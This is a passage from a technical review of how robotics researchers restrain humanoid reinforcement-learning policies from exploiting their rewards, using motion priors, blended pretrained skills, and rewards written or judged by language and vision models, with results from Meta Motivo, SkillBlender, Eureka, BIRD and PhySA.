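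The restraint reduced returns very little on seven of the eight tasks. But all seven involve moving from one place to another, and recordings of people contain plenty of that. The study was also done entirely in simulation, and how natural a motion looks in a ten-second clip is weak evidence about torque or heat.

### Reward scores and human ratings

The reduction in reward was much larger for Meta Motivo, a general-purpose controller that Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) describe in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. It trains once on about 29 hours of human motion and then accepts new rewards without further training.

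During training, the policy receives a code $z$ that selects a behaviour. A network $B$ turns each state into a list of numbers, and the average of $B$ over a recorded clip gives that clip's code. A discriminator receives a state together with a code, and the policy earns more when the states it visits under a code resemble the matching clip. For a new reward $r$, the program collects $n$ sample states and computes

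$$z=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

The policy then runs with this code. Computing the code and running an episode of 300 steps takes about 12 seconds.

Tirinzoni and colleagues compared Meta Motivo with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 45 rewards for behaviours such as walking, crawling, jumping and raising the arms. They trained TD3 from scratch for each reward. Meta Motivo earned 61% as much reward as TD3 on average. Fifty people who compared clips of the two rated them about equally successful at the tasks, but judged Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. On another 50 tasks, which required reaching a given pose, the raters preferred Meta Motivo's movement in 69% of cases and TD3's in 6%, although TD3 reached the pose more often by an automatic measure.

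Much of TD3's extra reward therefore came from behaviour that viewers did not count as doing the task better. This fits the pattern of reward hacking, but the 39% shortfall isn't a clean measure of how much the motion data lowers reward. TD3 had the advantage of being trained on each task separately. A larger version of Meta Motivo, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, reached 72% of TD3's reward, up from 61%, while still training on human motion, so part of the original shortfall came from the network's small size.

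### Exploiting a discriminator

A discriminator is a learned proxy for natural movement, and the policy trains to maximise its score. Unlike a fixed learned reward, the discriminator is continually retrained, which gives some protection against reward hacking. If the policy finds a strange movement that the discriminator scores highly, that movement enters the next batch of examples labelled as fake, and its score falls.

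Retraining the discriminator can't make up for information it never receives. In the A1 experiments, it received positions and velocities but not motor torques. A standing robot can push its feet outwards against the floor, straining its legs against each other, without changing its pose. The discriminator would then receive the same input as for a relaxed stance. An effort penalty or a torque limit is a simple way to limit this wasted effort.

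A discriminator given only two consecutive states at a time can also fail to detect a robot changing gait every second, or stepping forwards and backwards indefinitely, because each transition can look natural. Giving the discriminator a longer stretch of motion would help. Meta Motivo's discriminator addresses a related problem by checking each state against a particular behaviour, represented by a code, instead of the whole dataset. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed this code from the discriminator's input, the policy followed recorded motions less well, although its reward scores barely changed.

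Because the style reward is bounded, the task reward may also outweigh it, so the policy can learn unnatural motion even when the discriminator recognises it as unnatural. This probably explains the jerky shortcuts in PhysHSI. Wang and colleagues raised the weight of the style reward, but that weight needs tuning, as the weight of an ordinary penalty does, because too large a value makes the robot imitate people instead of doing the task.

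### Movements missing from the data

Staying close to the motion data hurts performance when a task needs a movement the data lacks. Meta Motivo's scores relative to TD3 vary widely across task groups.

| Tasks | Meta Motivo's reward as a share of TD3's |
|---|---|
| Standing | 89% |
| Walking and running | 87% |
| Sitting, lying and splits | 71% |
| Raising the arms | 57% |
| Crawling | 48% |
| Jumping | 38% |
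| Handstand | 16% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the method struggles with tasks far from the recordings, particularly movements on the ground. The clearest case is the handstand, where TD3 earned 251 points and Meta Motivo 41, so the restrained policy failed at a movement the simulated body could do. Missing data can't explain all the results in the table, which also include arm raising, a common human movement.

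The lack of object interactions in the data is a more serious gap for loco-manipulation. The team removed recordings in which people interacted with objects, such as stepping onto boxes, and the resulting controller can't handle objects. An engineer could record people carrying boxes, but a box of a different weight would call for a different posture. The recordings also lack good movements that only a robot can make, such as turning the waist further than a person could.

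A more varied dataset allows more tasks but restrains the motion in each one less. If the recordings include crawling, a discriminator that doesn't receive the task as an input will accept crawling when the robot should walk. The engineer then needs to select clips for each task or give the discriminator the intended behaviour as an input.

### A reference the robot cannot follow

Movement that looks human may still be impossible for a robot. Recordings can contain flickering joints or limbs that pass through the body, and both occur in the data used to train Meta Motivo. Even a clean recording comes from a body with different proportions, masses and muscles. Peng and colleagues adapted human clips for a simulated Atlas robot almost four times as heavy as their humanoid. Atlas walked as well as the humanoid, but scored 0.48 on a spinning kick, compared with the humanoid's 0.75.

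Bora set the simulated humanoid a leg-lifting task with an impossible reference motion. Bora had designed the motion by hand instead of recording a person, which would at least have shown that a human body can balance in it. Every joint angle was within its limits, but in the lifted pose the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot.

For a 69 kg robot, that offset produces a tipping moment of about 143 newton-metres. The ankle can't hold the robot up by pushing harder, because the foot would roll over its edge. If the robot started at rest in that pose, with its centre of mass a metre above the ground, the offset would double in about 0.4 seconds.

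Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration. Each change affected the quantity it targeted, but none made the robot stand on one leg once the exploration noise was off. They failed because the movement was impossible, which no reward can change. A large penalty for falling pushes the policy towards the closest movement, as measured by the tracking reward, that it can do without falling. That movement might not involve lifting a foot.

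A robot that keeps both feet down can also score quite well without any risk of falling. If one hip misses its target by 59 degrees, as Bora's did, for 30% of the motion and every other joint is perfect, DeepMimic's joint-angle term still gives the robot about 74% of the maximum.

The correction was geometric. Tilting the supporting leg sideways at the hip, with an opposite tilt at the ankle to keep the foot flat, moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 m per degree. Removing the whole offset would have taken

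$$\frac{0.21}{0.0095}\approx 22^\circ$$

Bora used 20 degrees, which was within the joint's 27-degree limit and left an offset of 2 cm. When the program played the corrected movement through the motors without a policy, the foot stayed clear of the ground throughout.

Correcting the reference was still not enough for the policy to find the movement through reward alone. The supporting leg tilted by only 1 to 3 degrees, when the target was 20. Bora then added the reference directly to the motor targets:

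$$q^*=q_0+0.5\,a+r(t)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reference's offset from the default pose. A policy that outputs zero now performs the movement, and training only has to correct its balance.

Checking whether the centre of mass is above the supporting foot takes seconds and would have exposed the error before any training. The check is valid only for slow movements and held poses, because a runner's centre of mass is often outside the supporting foot and the next step catches the fall. For fast movements, an engineer has to test the reference in a physics simulation. Playing it as a fixed sequence of motor targets, without a policy, is a useful start, but a failure is inconclusive because a policy that reacts to disturbances may keep the body balanced.

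## Blending pretrained skills

A designer can also restrain a robot by limiting what the learning algorithm controls. In SkillBlender, the policy that learns a new task commands pretrained skills and decides how much each one contributes to each joint. It can't set joint targets directly, so it can lunge at a target only if some blend of those skills produces a lunge. Kuang and colleagues claim this "naturally" restrains movement, without any penalties in the task reward.

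### From skills to joint targets

The method starts from SkillBench's four primitive skills: walking, reaching, squatting and stepping. Each skill is a separate network that outputs target angles for the whole body, so the walking skill also moves the arms and the reaching skill also controls the legs. On the H1, each network receives 63 numbers describing the robot's state, plus a subgoal. For walking, the subgoal is a velocity and a turning rate (three numbers). For reaching, it is the offset of each wrist from its target (six numbers), and for squatting, it is the difference between the current and desired pelvis heights (one number). Kuang and colleagues freeze the skills after training them.

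For each new task, a person chooses which skills to use. FarReach uses walking and reaching, and PackageCarry adds squatting. PPO then trains a high-level controller on the task reward alone. Each control step has five stages:

1. The controller receives the robot's state and the task goal. For each chosen skill $i$, it outputs a raw subgoal and a raw weight $\tilde W^i_m$ for every joint $m$.
2. The program clamps the subgoals to a fixed range, so the controller can't request an absurd walking speed.
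3. Each frozen skill turns the state and its subgoal into a joint target $a^i_m$ for every joint.
4. A softmax function converts the raw weights at each joint into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$W^i_m = \frac{e^{\tilde W^i_m}}{\sum_k e^{\tilde W^k_m}}$$

5. The final target for the joint is the weighted sum, which goes to the PD controller:

$$a_m = \sum_i W^i_m\, a^i_m$$

On FarReach, the high-level controller outputs 47 numbers per step (9 for subgoals and 38 for weights), while plain PPO outputs 19. The high-level controller therefore has more outputs to learn, but they can produce fewer movements.

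### One joint and two skills

Suppose the walking skill proposes a target of 0.2 radians for the right elbow and the reaching skill proposes 1.2. If $x_W$ and $x_R$ are their raw weights at that joint, reaching gets a share of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_R-x_W)}}$$

According to Kuang and colleagues, the raw weights lie between 0 and 1, so they can differ by at most 1. Each skill's share is therefore between $1/(1+e)\approx 0.27$ and $e/(1+e)\approx 0.73$, which puts the elbow target between 0.47 and 0.93 radians and means the controller can't switch either skill off. Even when the robot is standing still with its wrists on target, walking contributes at least 27% of the target for every joint, including those in the arms. With three skills, each share is between 0.16 and 0.58.

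The controller can partly get around this by changing the subgoals. To bring the elbow to 1.2 radians, it could set a more distant target point, so that the reaching skill outputs 1.57. The clamp limits how much it can do this.

The bound depends on the range of the raw weights. *MASkillBlender* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to teams of robots and lets the raw weights be any real numbers, so a difference of 3 gives one skill a 95% share of a joint. *LooperMuscle* (2026), which blends expert networks to make a humanoid follow recorded motion, adjusts the sharpness of the blend by dividing the raw weights by a temperature before the softmax. The temperature can differ between groups of joints, with sharper selection for the legs, where stability matters most, and softer blending for the arms. If the raw weights were between 0 and 1, a temperature of 0.25 would widen the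 range of shares from 0.27–0.73 to 0.02–0.98.

### How blending narrows the movements

Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, each joint's target must lie between the lowest and highest targets that the skills propose. If walking and reaching both propose nearly upright hip angles, no choice of weights can produce a target with a deep bend at the hips.

A separate weight for each joint lets the controller combine the legs of one skill's pose with the arms of the other's, as a robot must when it carries something while walking. With a single weight for the whole body, the controller could choose only poses on the straight line between the two. If it had to select one skill at each step, it could choose only between the two poses themselves.

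Without the softmax, the raw weights don't have to add up to 1, so the elbow in the example could go anywhere from 0 to 1.4 radians if targets are measured from the default pose. By varying the subgoals as well, the controller could set many joints almost freely, as plain PPO does. The limits on the weights are a more likely explanation for the restraint than the one Kuang and colleagues give, which is that the softmax adds non-linearity and avoids a direct linear combination of skills. The final action is still a linear combination of the skills' outputs.

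These limits apply to each joint separately, so they don't guarantee good whole-body movement. A pose halfway between a stride and a stance may be unbalanced even if every joint is within range.

### Choosing one skill, or multiplying them

Many earlier systems activated one skill at a time. Peng, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out in *MCP* that such a system would need a separate skill for every combination of activities a person can do at once, such as walking, speaking and carrying something.

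Their alternative, multiplicative compositional policies (MCP), multiplies the skills' probability distributions over actions, each raised to the power of its weight $w_i$. If skill $i$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_i^j$ and variance $v_i^j$ at joint $j$, the combined distribution is also Gaussian, with mean

$$\mu^j = \frac{\sum_i (w_i/v_i^j)\,\mu_i^j}{\sum_i w_i/v_i^j}$$

Each skill has one weight for the whole body, but it has more influence on joints where its variance is small. For example, if two skills have equal weights and variances of 0.01 and 0.09 at a joint, the one with the smaller variance supplies 90% of the target. The controller can nearly switch a skill off by setting its weight close to zero.

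Peng and colleagues tested MCP on simulated animation characters, using eight skills learned from clips of walking and turning. When a two-legged character had to carry a box to a target, MCP scored 0.575, compared with 0.013 for a mixture that activated one skill at a time and 0.027 for training from scratch. But training from scratch did better than reusing skills on a held-out task with a simulated ant, scoring 0.951 to MCP's 0.812.

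Kuang and colleagues used both approaches as baselines for SkillBlender. They describe their version of MCP as averaging the skills with scalar weights. If this version leaves out the variances, every joint gets the same mixture, which makes it less flexible than the original.

### Results on the H1

Kuang and colleagues compared SkillBlender with five other methods, training all six on the same task rewards and testing each for 20 runs per task. Plain PPO and DreamerV3 learned from scratch. A sequential baseline selected one skill at each step, and MCP averaged the skills. A baseline from HumanoidBench trained a controller on top of a single two-handed reaching policy.

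| Task and error limit | Method | Final error (cm) | Tilt (rad) | Torque (N·m) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FarReach, 5 cm | PPO | 1.6 | 0.242 | 23.4 | 36.9 |
| | MCP | 4.5 | 0.018 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| | SkillBlender | 2.1 | 0.045 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| PackageCarry, 10 cm | PPO | 2.0 | 0.331 | 44.5 | 53.0 |
| | MCP | 15.2 | 0.032 | 18.0 | 28.4 |
| | SkillBlender | 1.3 | 0.043 | 21.3 | 28.9 |
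| BoxTransfer, 5 cm | PPO | 43.3 | 0.160 | 46.8 | 37.6 |
| | Sequential | 45.8 | 0.028 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| | SkillBlender | 0.7 | 0.055 | 16.7 | 17.0 |

SkillBlender's mean error was within the limit on all eight tasks, compared with five for PPO, four for MCP and three for DreamerV3. The sequential baseline failed all eight, and the HumanoidBench baseline failed all seven it could attempt. As on BoxPush, the sequential baseline's excellent feasibility figures on BoxTransfer mean little, because it left the box 46 cm from its target.

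On FarReach, the restraint reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. The 0.5 cm gap between PPO and SkillBlender is smaller than the standard deviation across test runs for either method (0.8 and 1.2 cm). On PackageCarry, SkillBlender was more accurate than PPO and used less effort. However, the standard deviations cover only repeated tests, and results could vary more across repeated training runs.

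The skills may help by excluding movements that exploit the reward, or by making a good movement easier to find. Kuang and colleagues credit the skills with both effects, but their comparison reports errors and feasibility metrics without returns. All the methods used the same rewards in training, so the returns would help separate the two explanations.

The MCP results suggest that the restraint comes mostly from the skills rather than the per-joint weights. MCP tilted less than SkillBlender on all three easy tasks and did better on all five measures for ButtonPress. The per-joint weights let SkillBlender complete harder tasks, but they also seem to make it lean slightly more.

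A bad skill can also carry its faults into new tasks. For the HumanoidBench baseline, Kuang and colleagues froze the reaching policy that PPO had learned on FarReach, where plain PPO learned to lean. On PackageLift, the robot using this baseline tilted by an average of 1.143 radians (65 degrees) and left the package 57 cm from the required height. They attribute the baseline's weakness to its single low-level policy, which does not separate the robot's different abilities, but the reaching policy's faults may also contribute.

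DreamerV3's results are harder to interpret because it trained with 16 parallel simulations, while the other methods used 4,096. Kuang and colleagues chose the lower number for speed and stability. Model-based algorithms like DreamerV3 can learn more from each step, but the comparison does not show how well it would perform with an amount of experience similar to the other methods'.

### Removing parts of the method

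When Kuang and colleagues removed the softmax, the average torque rose almost to plain PPO's level on all three tasks they tested.

| Task | Torque with softmax (N·m) | Torque without softmax (N·m) | Torque with plain PPO (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FarReach | 13.5 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| BoxPush | 15.0 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| PackageCarry | 21.3 | 39.9 | 44.5 |

This is what we'd expect if removing the softmax lets the controller move the joints almost freely. The error on BoxPush also rose from 0.9 to 9.4 cm, past the 5 cm limit. The frozen skills still had some effect. Without the softmax, the robot tilted by 0.13 to 0.21 radians, compared with 0.24 to 0.58 under plain PPO.

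On FarReach, removing either skill made the robot fail but did not make it lean much. The error was 41 cm without the walking skill and 17 cm without the reaching skill, while the tilt stayed near or below 0.05 radians. Kuang and colleagues conclude that both skills are essential, but on BoxPush the robot still met the error limit without the walking skill, with an error of 3.2 cm.

They also replaced the four skills with policies trained to follow human motion. HumanPlus, which tracks whole-body movements, completed all three tasks when a high-level controller chose its targets, but it tilted by 0.207 to 0.258 radians. On FarReach, it tilted nearly as much as plain PPO. Human motion data did not prevent the leaning, probably because the controller could choose leaning poses as targets. Puppeteer has the same weakness in principle.

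ExBody controls the upper and lower body separately. It tilted much less, by 0.036 to 0.093 radians, but on PackageCarry it left the package 41 cm from its destination. These trackers were low-level policies under a newly trained controller, so the results don't show how well either tracker follows human motion.

### Whether the restraint is natural

The task rewards have only one or two terms, but the skills required much more engineering. Kuang and colleagues trained them with dense rewards that included subgoal, regularisation and gait terms, and these rewards still had to be tuned. SkillBlender moves this work to pretraining, so several tasks can share the resulting skills.

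That can be worthwhile. Suppose tuning a dense reward takes a week, whether for a skill or a whole task. Four skills then take four weeks, and if the tasks themselves need almost no tuning, reusing the skills saves time from the fifth task onwards. However, a new robot needs new skills. Hu and colleagues used the published skills for the H1 but trained their own for the G1.

The skill rewards are also sensitive to their weights. In *SkillBlenderLC*, a small extension project, language models wrote a reward for the squatting skill. Most of the models reproduced the original reward's structure, but incorrect numerical values often produced unstable or ineffective policies.

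The skills may exclude the worst exploits, but the task reward can still favour unwanted movements within the range that they allow.

The G1 results suggest that this matters in practice. On FarReach, the robot tilted by 0.214 radians with SkillBlender and 0.220 with plain PPO, so blending skills hardly reduced the leaning. On PackageCarry, SkillBlender moved the package to within 6 cm of its destination, but the robot's pelvis averaged only 0.324 m above the ground, compared with 0.773 m when the same robot lifted a package. It probably carried the package in a very deep crouch or on its knees, which may be acceptable in a simulator but would be an odd way to carry packages in a real warehouse.

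SkillBlender's high power on FootballShoot is less clearly a fault. On the H1, it used 92.8 watts per joint against PPO's 54.5, but its torque was lower (26.1 N·m against 48.0). Dividing power by torque gives a rough average joint speed, weighted towards the joints that exert the most torque, of about 3.6 rad/s for SkillBlender and 1.1 rad/s for PPO. A kick needs fast joints, so kicking properly may require the extra power, though the data can't rule out some wasted movement.

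Blending can also produce abrupt commands. In the elbow example, changing the reaching skill's share from 0.27 to 0.73 in a single control step moves the target by 0.46 radians. With a controller gain of 40 N·m per radian, the requested torque jumps by 18 N·m. The softmax doesn't prevent this, and the task reward doesn't penalise it. *RPG* (2026), which blends fighting skills on a humanoid, adds a penalty for rapid changes in the weights because such changes can make the motion unstable.

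Blending also risks putting a skill in states it did not encounter in training, because other skills are controlling the same body. The reaching skill was trained with the robot standing still, but on FarReach it must also respond while the robot is walking. Kuang and colleagues report that their skills can fail to start moving properly from highly unusual poses, even after training with randomised physics. They do not report whether blending itself leads to such poses.

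### Other robots and hardware

Judged by the limits set for the H1, SkillBlender failed BoxTransfer on both other robots, leaving the box 34 cm from its target on the G1 and 32 cm on the H1-2. On the H1-2, it also failed PackageLift, missing the required height by 56 cm, and its BoxPush error was right at the 5 cm limit. Plain PPO failed six of its eight tasks on the G1, including BoxTransfer and PackageLift.

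Kuang and colleagues blame the G1 and H1-2's extra ankle joints, which make balancing harder. Skill quality is another possible cause, since each robot has its own set of skills. Hu and colleagues found larger position and heading errors on a G1 walking task and suggested that their G1 walking skill might be responsible. Training several versions of each skill and comparing the results on the same task would test this explanation.

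Kuang and colleagues ran only primitive skills on hardware. A real H1 repeatedly reached and squatted on command, using skills trained with wider randomisation of the physics. The team did not run any of the eight task policies on a real robot, citing the sim-to-real gap and the policies' dependence on exact object positions, which the simulator provides. The low torque and tilt figures are therefore predictions of how well the movements would suit hardware.

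Camera images could replace the exact positions, but that approach is not ready either. Kuang and colleagues trained BoxPush policies on 64-by-48-pixel images, using up to 64 parallel simulations. SkillBlender got the highest reward, 37.9 compared with 34.0 for DreamerV3 and 32.3 for PPO, but none of the three methods completed the task.

### Follow-up work

Hu and colleagues came closest to an independent test when they used the published H1 skills in SkillBench to train teams of simulated robots. In the Carry task, two robots move a large box through the air. In Push, two robots push a heavy box along the ground, and in Move, three robots walk to separate targets without colliding.

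One study compared its own method for controlling a team of robots with SkillBlender and TeamHOI. In its own method, every robot runs a copy of the same controller on its own observations. The study adapted SkillBlender so that one controller commands the whole team. TeamHOI used an adversarial motion prior built from human recordings. The study tested the best policy from each method for 50 runs.

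| Task | Adapted SkillBlender | MASkillBlender | TeamHOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Push | 84% | 86% | 78% |
| Move | 10% | 100% | Did not learn the task |

The results on Carry and Push are good evidence that the published skills work beyond the original eight tasks. The low score on Move is more likely due to coordination than to the skills. Move uses only the walking skill, so the softmax always gives that skill a share of 1, and the controller only chooses walking commands.

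Hu and colleagues also tested the policies in a second simulator, MuJoCo. The Move policy succeeded in 99 of 100 runs without further training. The Carry policy needed brief extra training with more varied physics, after which it brought the box to within 10 cm of the target in 92% of runs. These results make it less likely that the movements depend on a flaw in one physics engine. They did not test the policies on real robots.

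Their study is weaker evidence about restraint because they report returns, errors and success rates but not tilt, torque or power. In another task, two robots exchange boxes across a table, and they added a reward for keeping the wrists and elbows above the table. The skills alone may not have kept the arms clear. If so, they were again adding a reward term to prevent a particular unwanted movement.

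A second group has added the method to its own software. RoboVerse's *SkillBlender RL* includes all four skills, all eight tasks and some trained policies, but gives no scores to compare with the originals. It lists randomised physics, pushing the robot and transfer to other simulators as unfinished.

Other recent systems keep skills separate instead of blending them. *TeleGate* (2026), a system for controlling a humanoid remotely, uses frozen experts for different kinds of motion and selects one at every control step. The paper gives the example of a squatting robot, which a jumping expert would make gather power and a recovery expert would make stand up steadily. An average of the two might do neither properly. Selection suits this system because each expert can control the whole body for its own kind of motion. SkillBlender's skills mostly provide different abilities that a task needs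 at the same time, which explains why the sequential baseline did so badly.

*Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), in which a robot rearranges boxes, uses one pretrained controller for the whole body. Each skill sends the controller instructions for only part of the movement, such as the walking speed or the position of the upper body, and the controller produces all 20 joint targets. Changing or adding a skill therefore doesn't require another low-level controller, but every skill depends on how well this one handles its instructions.

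## Rewards written by language models and motion judged by vision models

SkillBlender's short task rewards depend on skills that people trained with long, hand-tuned rewards. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error. The paper's method, also called Eureka, uses GPT-4, a large language model, to do this instead.

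### Searching over reward code

Eureka starts from a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, then runs a loop:

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions as Python programs.
2. PPO trains a policy on each program that runs.
3. A separate task score $F$, such as the success rate, measures each policy.
4. The program keeps the reward whose policy scored highest and sends the model a text summary of how training went.
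5. The model writes 16 revisions of that reward, and the loop repeats, for five rounds in all.

If $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that training produces from reward $R$, the loop searches for

$$\max_R\ F\big(\mathcal{A}(R)\big)$$

Training directly on $F$ is often impractical because $F$ may be zero until the robot finishes the task. The generated reward gives feedback before then.

The summary lists the value of each reward term and the task score at several points during training. For example, a term that never changes may need a larger weight. When Ma and colleagues sent only the task score, results on nine tasks fell by an average of 28.6%. With the full summary, Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

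*Text2Reward* (2023) describes a similar method that gives the language model a compact description of the environment. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards roughly matched or beat those trained on expert rewards in learning speed and success rate. People can also suggest corrections, which the model uses to revise the reward code.

### How exploits get through

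A policy can exploit a generated reward just as it can a handwritten one. The search adds a second risk, because it selects whichever reward gives the highest $F$. Suppose $F$ is running speed. A reward with a torque penalty produces a steady run at 1.9 m/s, and a reward without one produces a violent run at 2.0 m/s. The loop keeps the second reward and bases the next 16 on it.

The summary is unlikely to reveal the problem because it contains only numbers, with no record of the motion. It also covers only the terms the model included in the reward, so if there is no term for the waist, the summary will not show that the waist is jammed against its stop. Even the included terms can mislead, since an average of 0.9 for standing upright could come from a slight, constant lean or from a robot that stands perfectly for 90% of the run and then lies down.

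In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) found a clear exploit when they trained a simulated humanoid on a reward that Eureka had produced. After ten million training steps, the robot kept moving its legs but stayed within 3 millimetres of its starting point. The reward function rewarded staying upright and did not penalise staying in place. A search that used distance travelled as its task score $F$ should have discarded this reward, so the choice of $F$ matters as much as the code that the model writes.

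A person watching the robot can comment on aspects of its motion that the numbers don't measure. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. The robot ran slightly slower than one trained with the best automatic reward, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its gait.

### Asking for safe motion

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to real robots in *DrEureka*. They point out that a policy can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting the motors, so the search favours rewards without safety terms. Adding a penalty after the search is risky, because too large a penalty can make the robot overcautious. They instead put a safety instruction in the prompt, so that the model balances the safety terms against the task terms from the start.

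For the four-legged Unitree Go1, the instruction was to run steadily with the torso at a height of 0.34 m, minimal changes of action, smooth leg movements and joints kept away from their limits.

DrEureka then chooses how to randomise the physics. It varies one parameter at a time, such as friction, and records the range over which the first policy still works. The language model picks narrower ranges within those limits, and PPO trains new policies with them. On a five-metre track, with a target speed of 2 m/s, the real Go1 achieved these average speeds:

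| Reward | Randomised physics | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | Ranges chosen by the model | 1.66 |
| Written by people | Ranges chosen by people | 1.32 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the safety instruction, since neither policy trained with randomised physics. But they compare particular rewards, and another run of the search might have produced better or worse ones. The physics ranges also mattered. When the language model chose ranges without the tested limits, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many triggered the robot's power protection.

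The prompts also contain a lot of engineering knowledge. Ma and colleagues, for example, told the model to use a torque weight near 0.00001 for a task where the robot balanced on a yoga ball. The engineer still has to anticipate what might go wrong, but can describe much of it in words instead of code.

### Reward design in 2026

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a program that implements 14 published methods as different settings of one loop. The researchers compared six of them on up to 21 tasks, using Claude Opus 5 to write every reward. REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, was the strongest overall, and the other methods performed similarly.

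They also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped. Two simple ones were summarising the feedback and keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training. Adding feedback on individual reward terms gave no clear benefit, in contrast to Eureka's 28.6%. The two experiments used different tasks, language models and base methods, so the importance of that feedback probably depends on the set-up.

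Better search did not produce better movement. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. Of the 67 policies they rated on HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, nine exceeded 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and all nine looked unnatural. The researchers also wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the learned policies, so the loophole is in the benchmark's reward rather than the training method. For example, the walking reward has no term for the direction the robot faces.

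In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Choosing rewards by video

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can rate a video of the robot, which is useful when no task score exists. In a method called RDA, the model divides the task into steps and rates frames of each policy's performance against them. The loop then keeps the reward whose policy was rated best.

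The BIRD researchers added five design choices to RDA and named the result ERA-U. Its judge also receives measurements of the robot's state. ERA-U ranked second of eight methods by benchmark score, although its search never used that score. ERA-S, an otherwise identical method that selects rewards by the benchmark's own reward, ranked first. ERA-U's rank is good evidence that a visual judge can help choose between rewards, but weak evidence about the quality of the motion, because the ranking uses benchmark scores that a robot can earn by hopping backwards.

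The judge was also least reliable on good policies. Its completion ratings for low-scoring policies were about as close to the benchmark score as people's were, but for high-scoring policies its average error rose to about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. A search that relies on the judge may therefore stop improving once its policies are fairly good.

Some of what matters is hard to see on video. Human completion ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on the Meta-World manipulation tasks, but only at 0.36 on the assistive tasks and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. Contact force is not visible, and speed is hard to judge when the gait is strange. Frame sampling makes this worse, since the judge receives 20 frames from each run. For a 20-second HumanoidBench episode, that is one frame per second, too few to reveal a limb that shakes several times between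 frames. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving the judge measurements such as velocity when the task depends on them.

### Automatic checks on a reward

Some methods test a reward before training on it. CARD, one of the methods in BIRD, checks whether a new reward ranks stored successful attempts above failed ones. While developing ERA-U, the researchers tried a related check, which required each reward to pay an expert controller more than a random policy:

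$$J(\pi_{\text{expert}},R) > J(\pi_{\text{random}},R)$$

It rejected none of roughly 600 rewards, and the researchers removed it. The check could not have caught most exploits, because an exploit is a policy for which

$$J(\pi_{\text{exploit}},R) > J(\pi_{\text{expert}},R)$$

and that policy usually does not exist until training has found it. A comparison after training is more informative. If the new policy earns more than the expert on $R$ but does worse on the task score, the reward is paying for something other than the task. This requires an expert to compare with and a task score that is not itself open to the same exploit.

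### A vision model's taste in movement

A visual judge can also contribute to the reward during training. PhySA does this for Humanoid-v5, a standard simulated humanoid in the MuJoCo physics engine. Its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{VLM}} + r_{\text{phys}} + r_{\text{prior}}$$

The task reward is for walking at 0.5 m/s and staying upright, with penalties for height errors and effort. A motion prior, fitted to human recordings, stays the same in the main comparisons. An engineer can switch off each of the other two terms independently.

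The vision channel, $r_{\text{VLM}}$, comes from GPT-4o, which rates a clip of the robot from 0 to 10 every 200,000 steps. The physical channel, $r_{\text{phys}}$, contains penalties intended to reduce joint acceleration. Every 2.5 million steps, a program checks the training logs for stability, energy use and episode reward. If stability has fallen or nothing has improved, it changes a specific term, for example by increasing the penalty for using the knees. It did so at three of eight checkpoints.

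Fu and colleagues had four vision-language models rate about 100 clips each, and all four gave higher scores to jerkier motion. The correlations between joint roughness and score were 0.82 and 0.49 for two versions of GPT-4o, 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaging 0.66. They suggest that the models treat large, energetic movements as confident and small, smooth ones as stiff. By contrast, the robotics researchers whose choices trained HumanScore tended to prefer less jerky motion.

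The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clips came from two policies, one much smoother than the other. If two equally large groups differ by $d$ within-group standard deviations in both roughness and score, and the two are unrelated inside each group, the pooled correlation is still

$$\frac{d^2/4}{1+d^2/4}$$

This equals 0.66 when $d$ is about 2.8. The models could therefore have been responding to another difference between the policies, such as posture.

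A second test by Fu and colleagues also casts doubt on the idea that the vision models simply rate jerky movement higher. They trained policies to hold the torso upright and swing the arms symmetrically, without restraining jerky leg movements. These policies had about five to six times PhySA's joint acceleration but similar average ratings, at 4.8 to 5.0 compared with 4.9 for PhySA. They had half as much training as PhySA, so longer training might have changed the result. Still, a high rating from these models is not evidence that a movement is smooth.

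### A score that can reward only survival

The vision channel alone raised joint acceleration by 136%, while the physical channel alone lowered it by 29.8%. The way PhySA uses the vision model's score makes it unlikely that the robot learned a jerky style because the vision model scored it highly.

PhySA first smooths each new score $s$ into a running average, then centres it:

$$\bar s \leftarrow 0.8\,\bar s + 0.2\,s, \qquad r_{\text{VLM}} = \frac{\bar s}{10} - 0.5$$

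It adds the same value to every step until the next query. With an average score of 6, every step earns an extra $k = 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ points, whatever the robot does. Over an episode of $T$ steps, this adds

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t k = k\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

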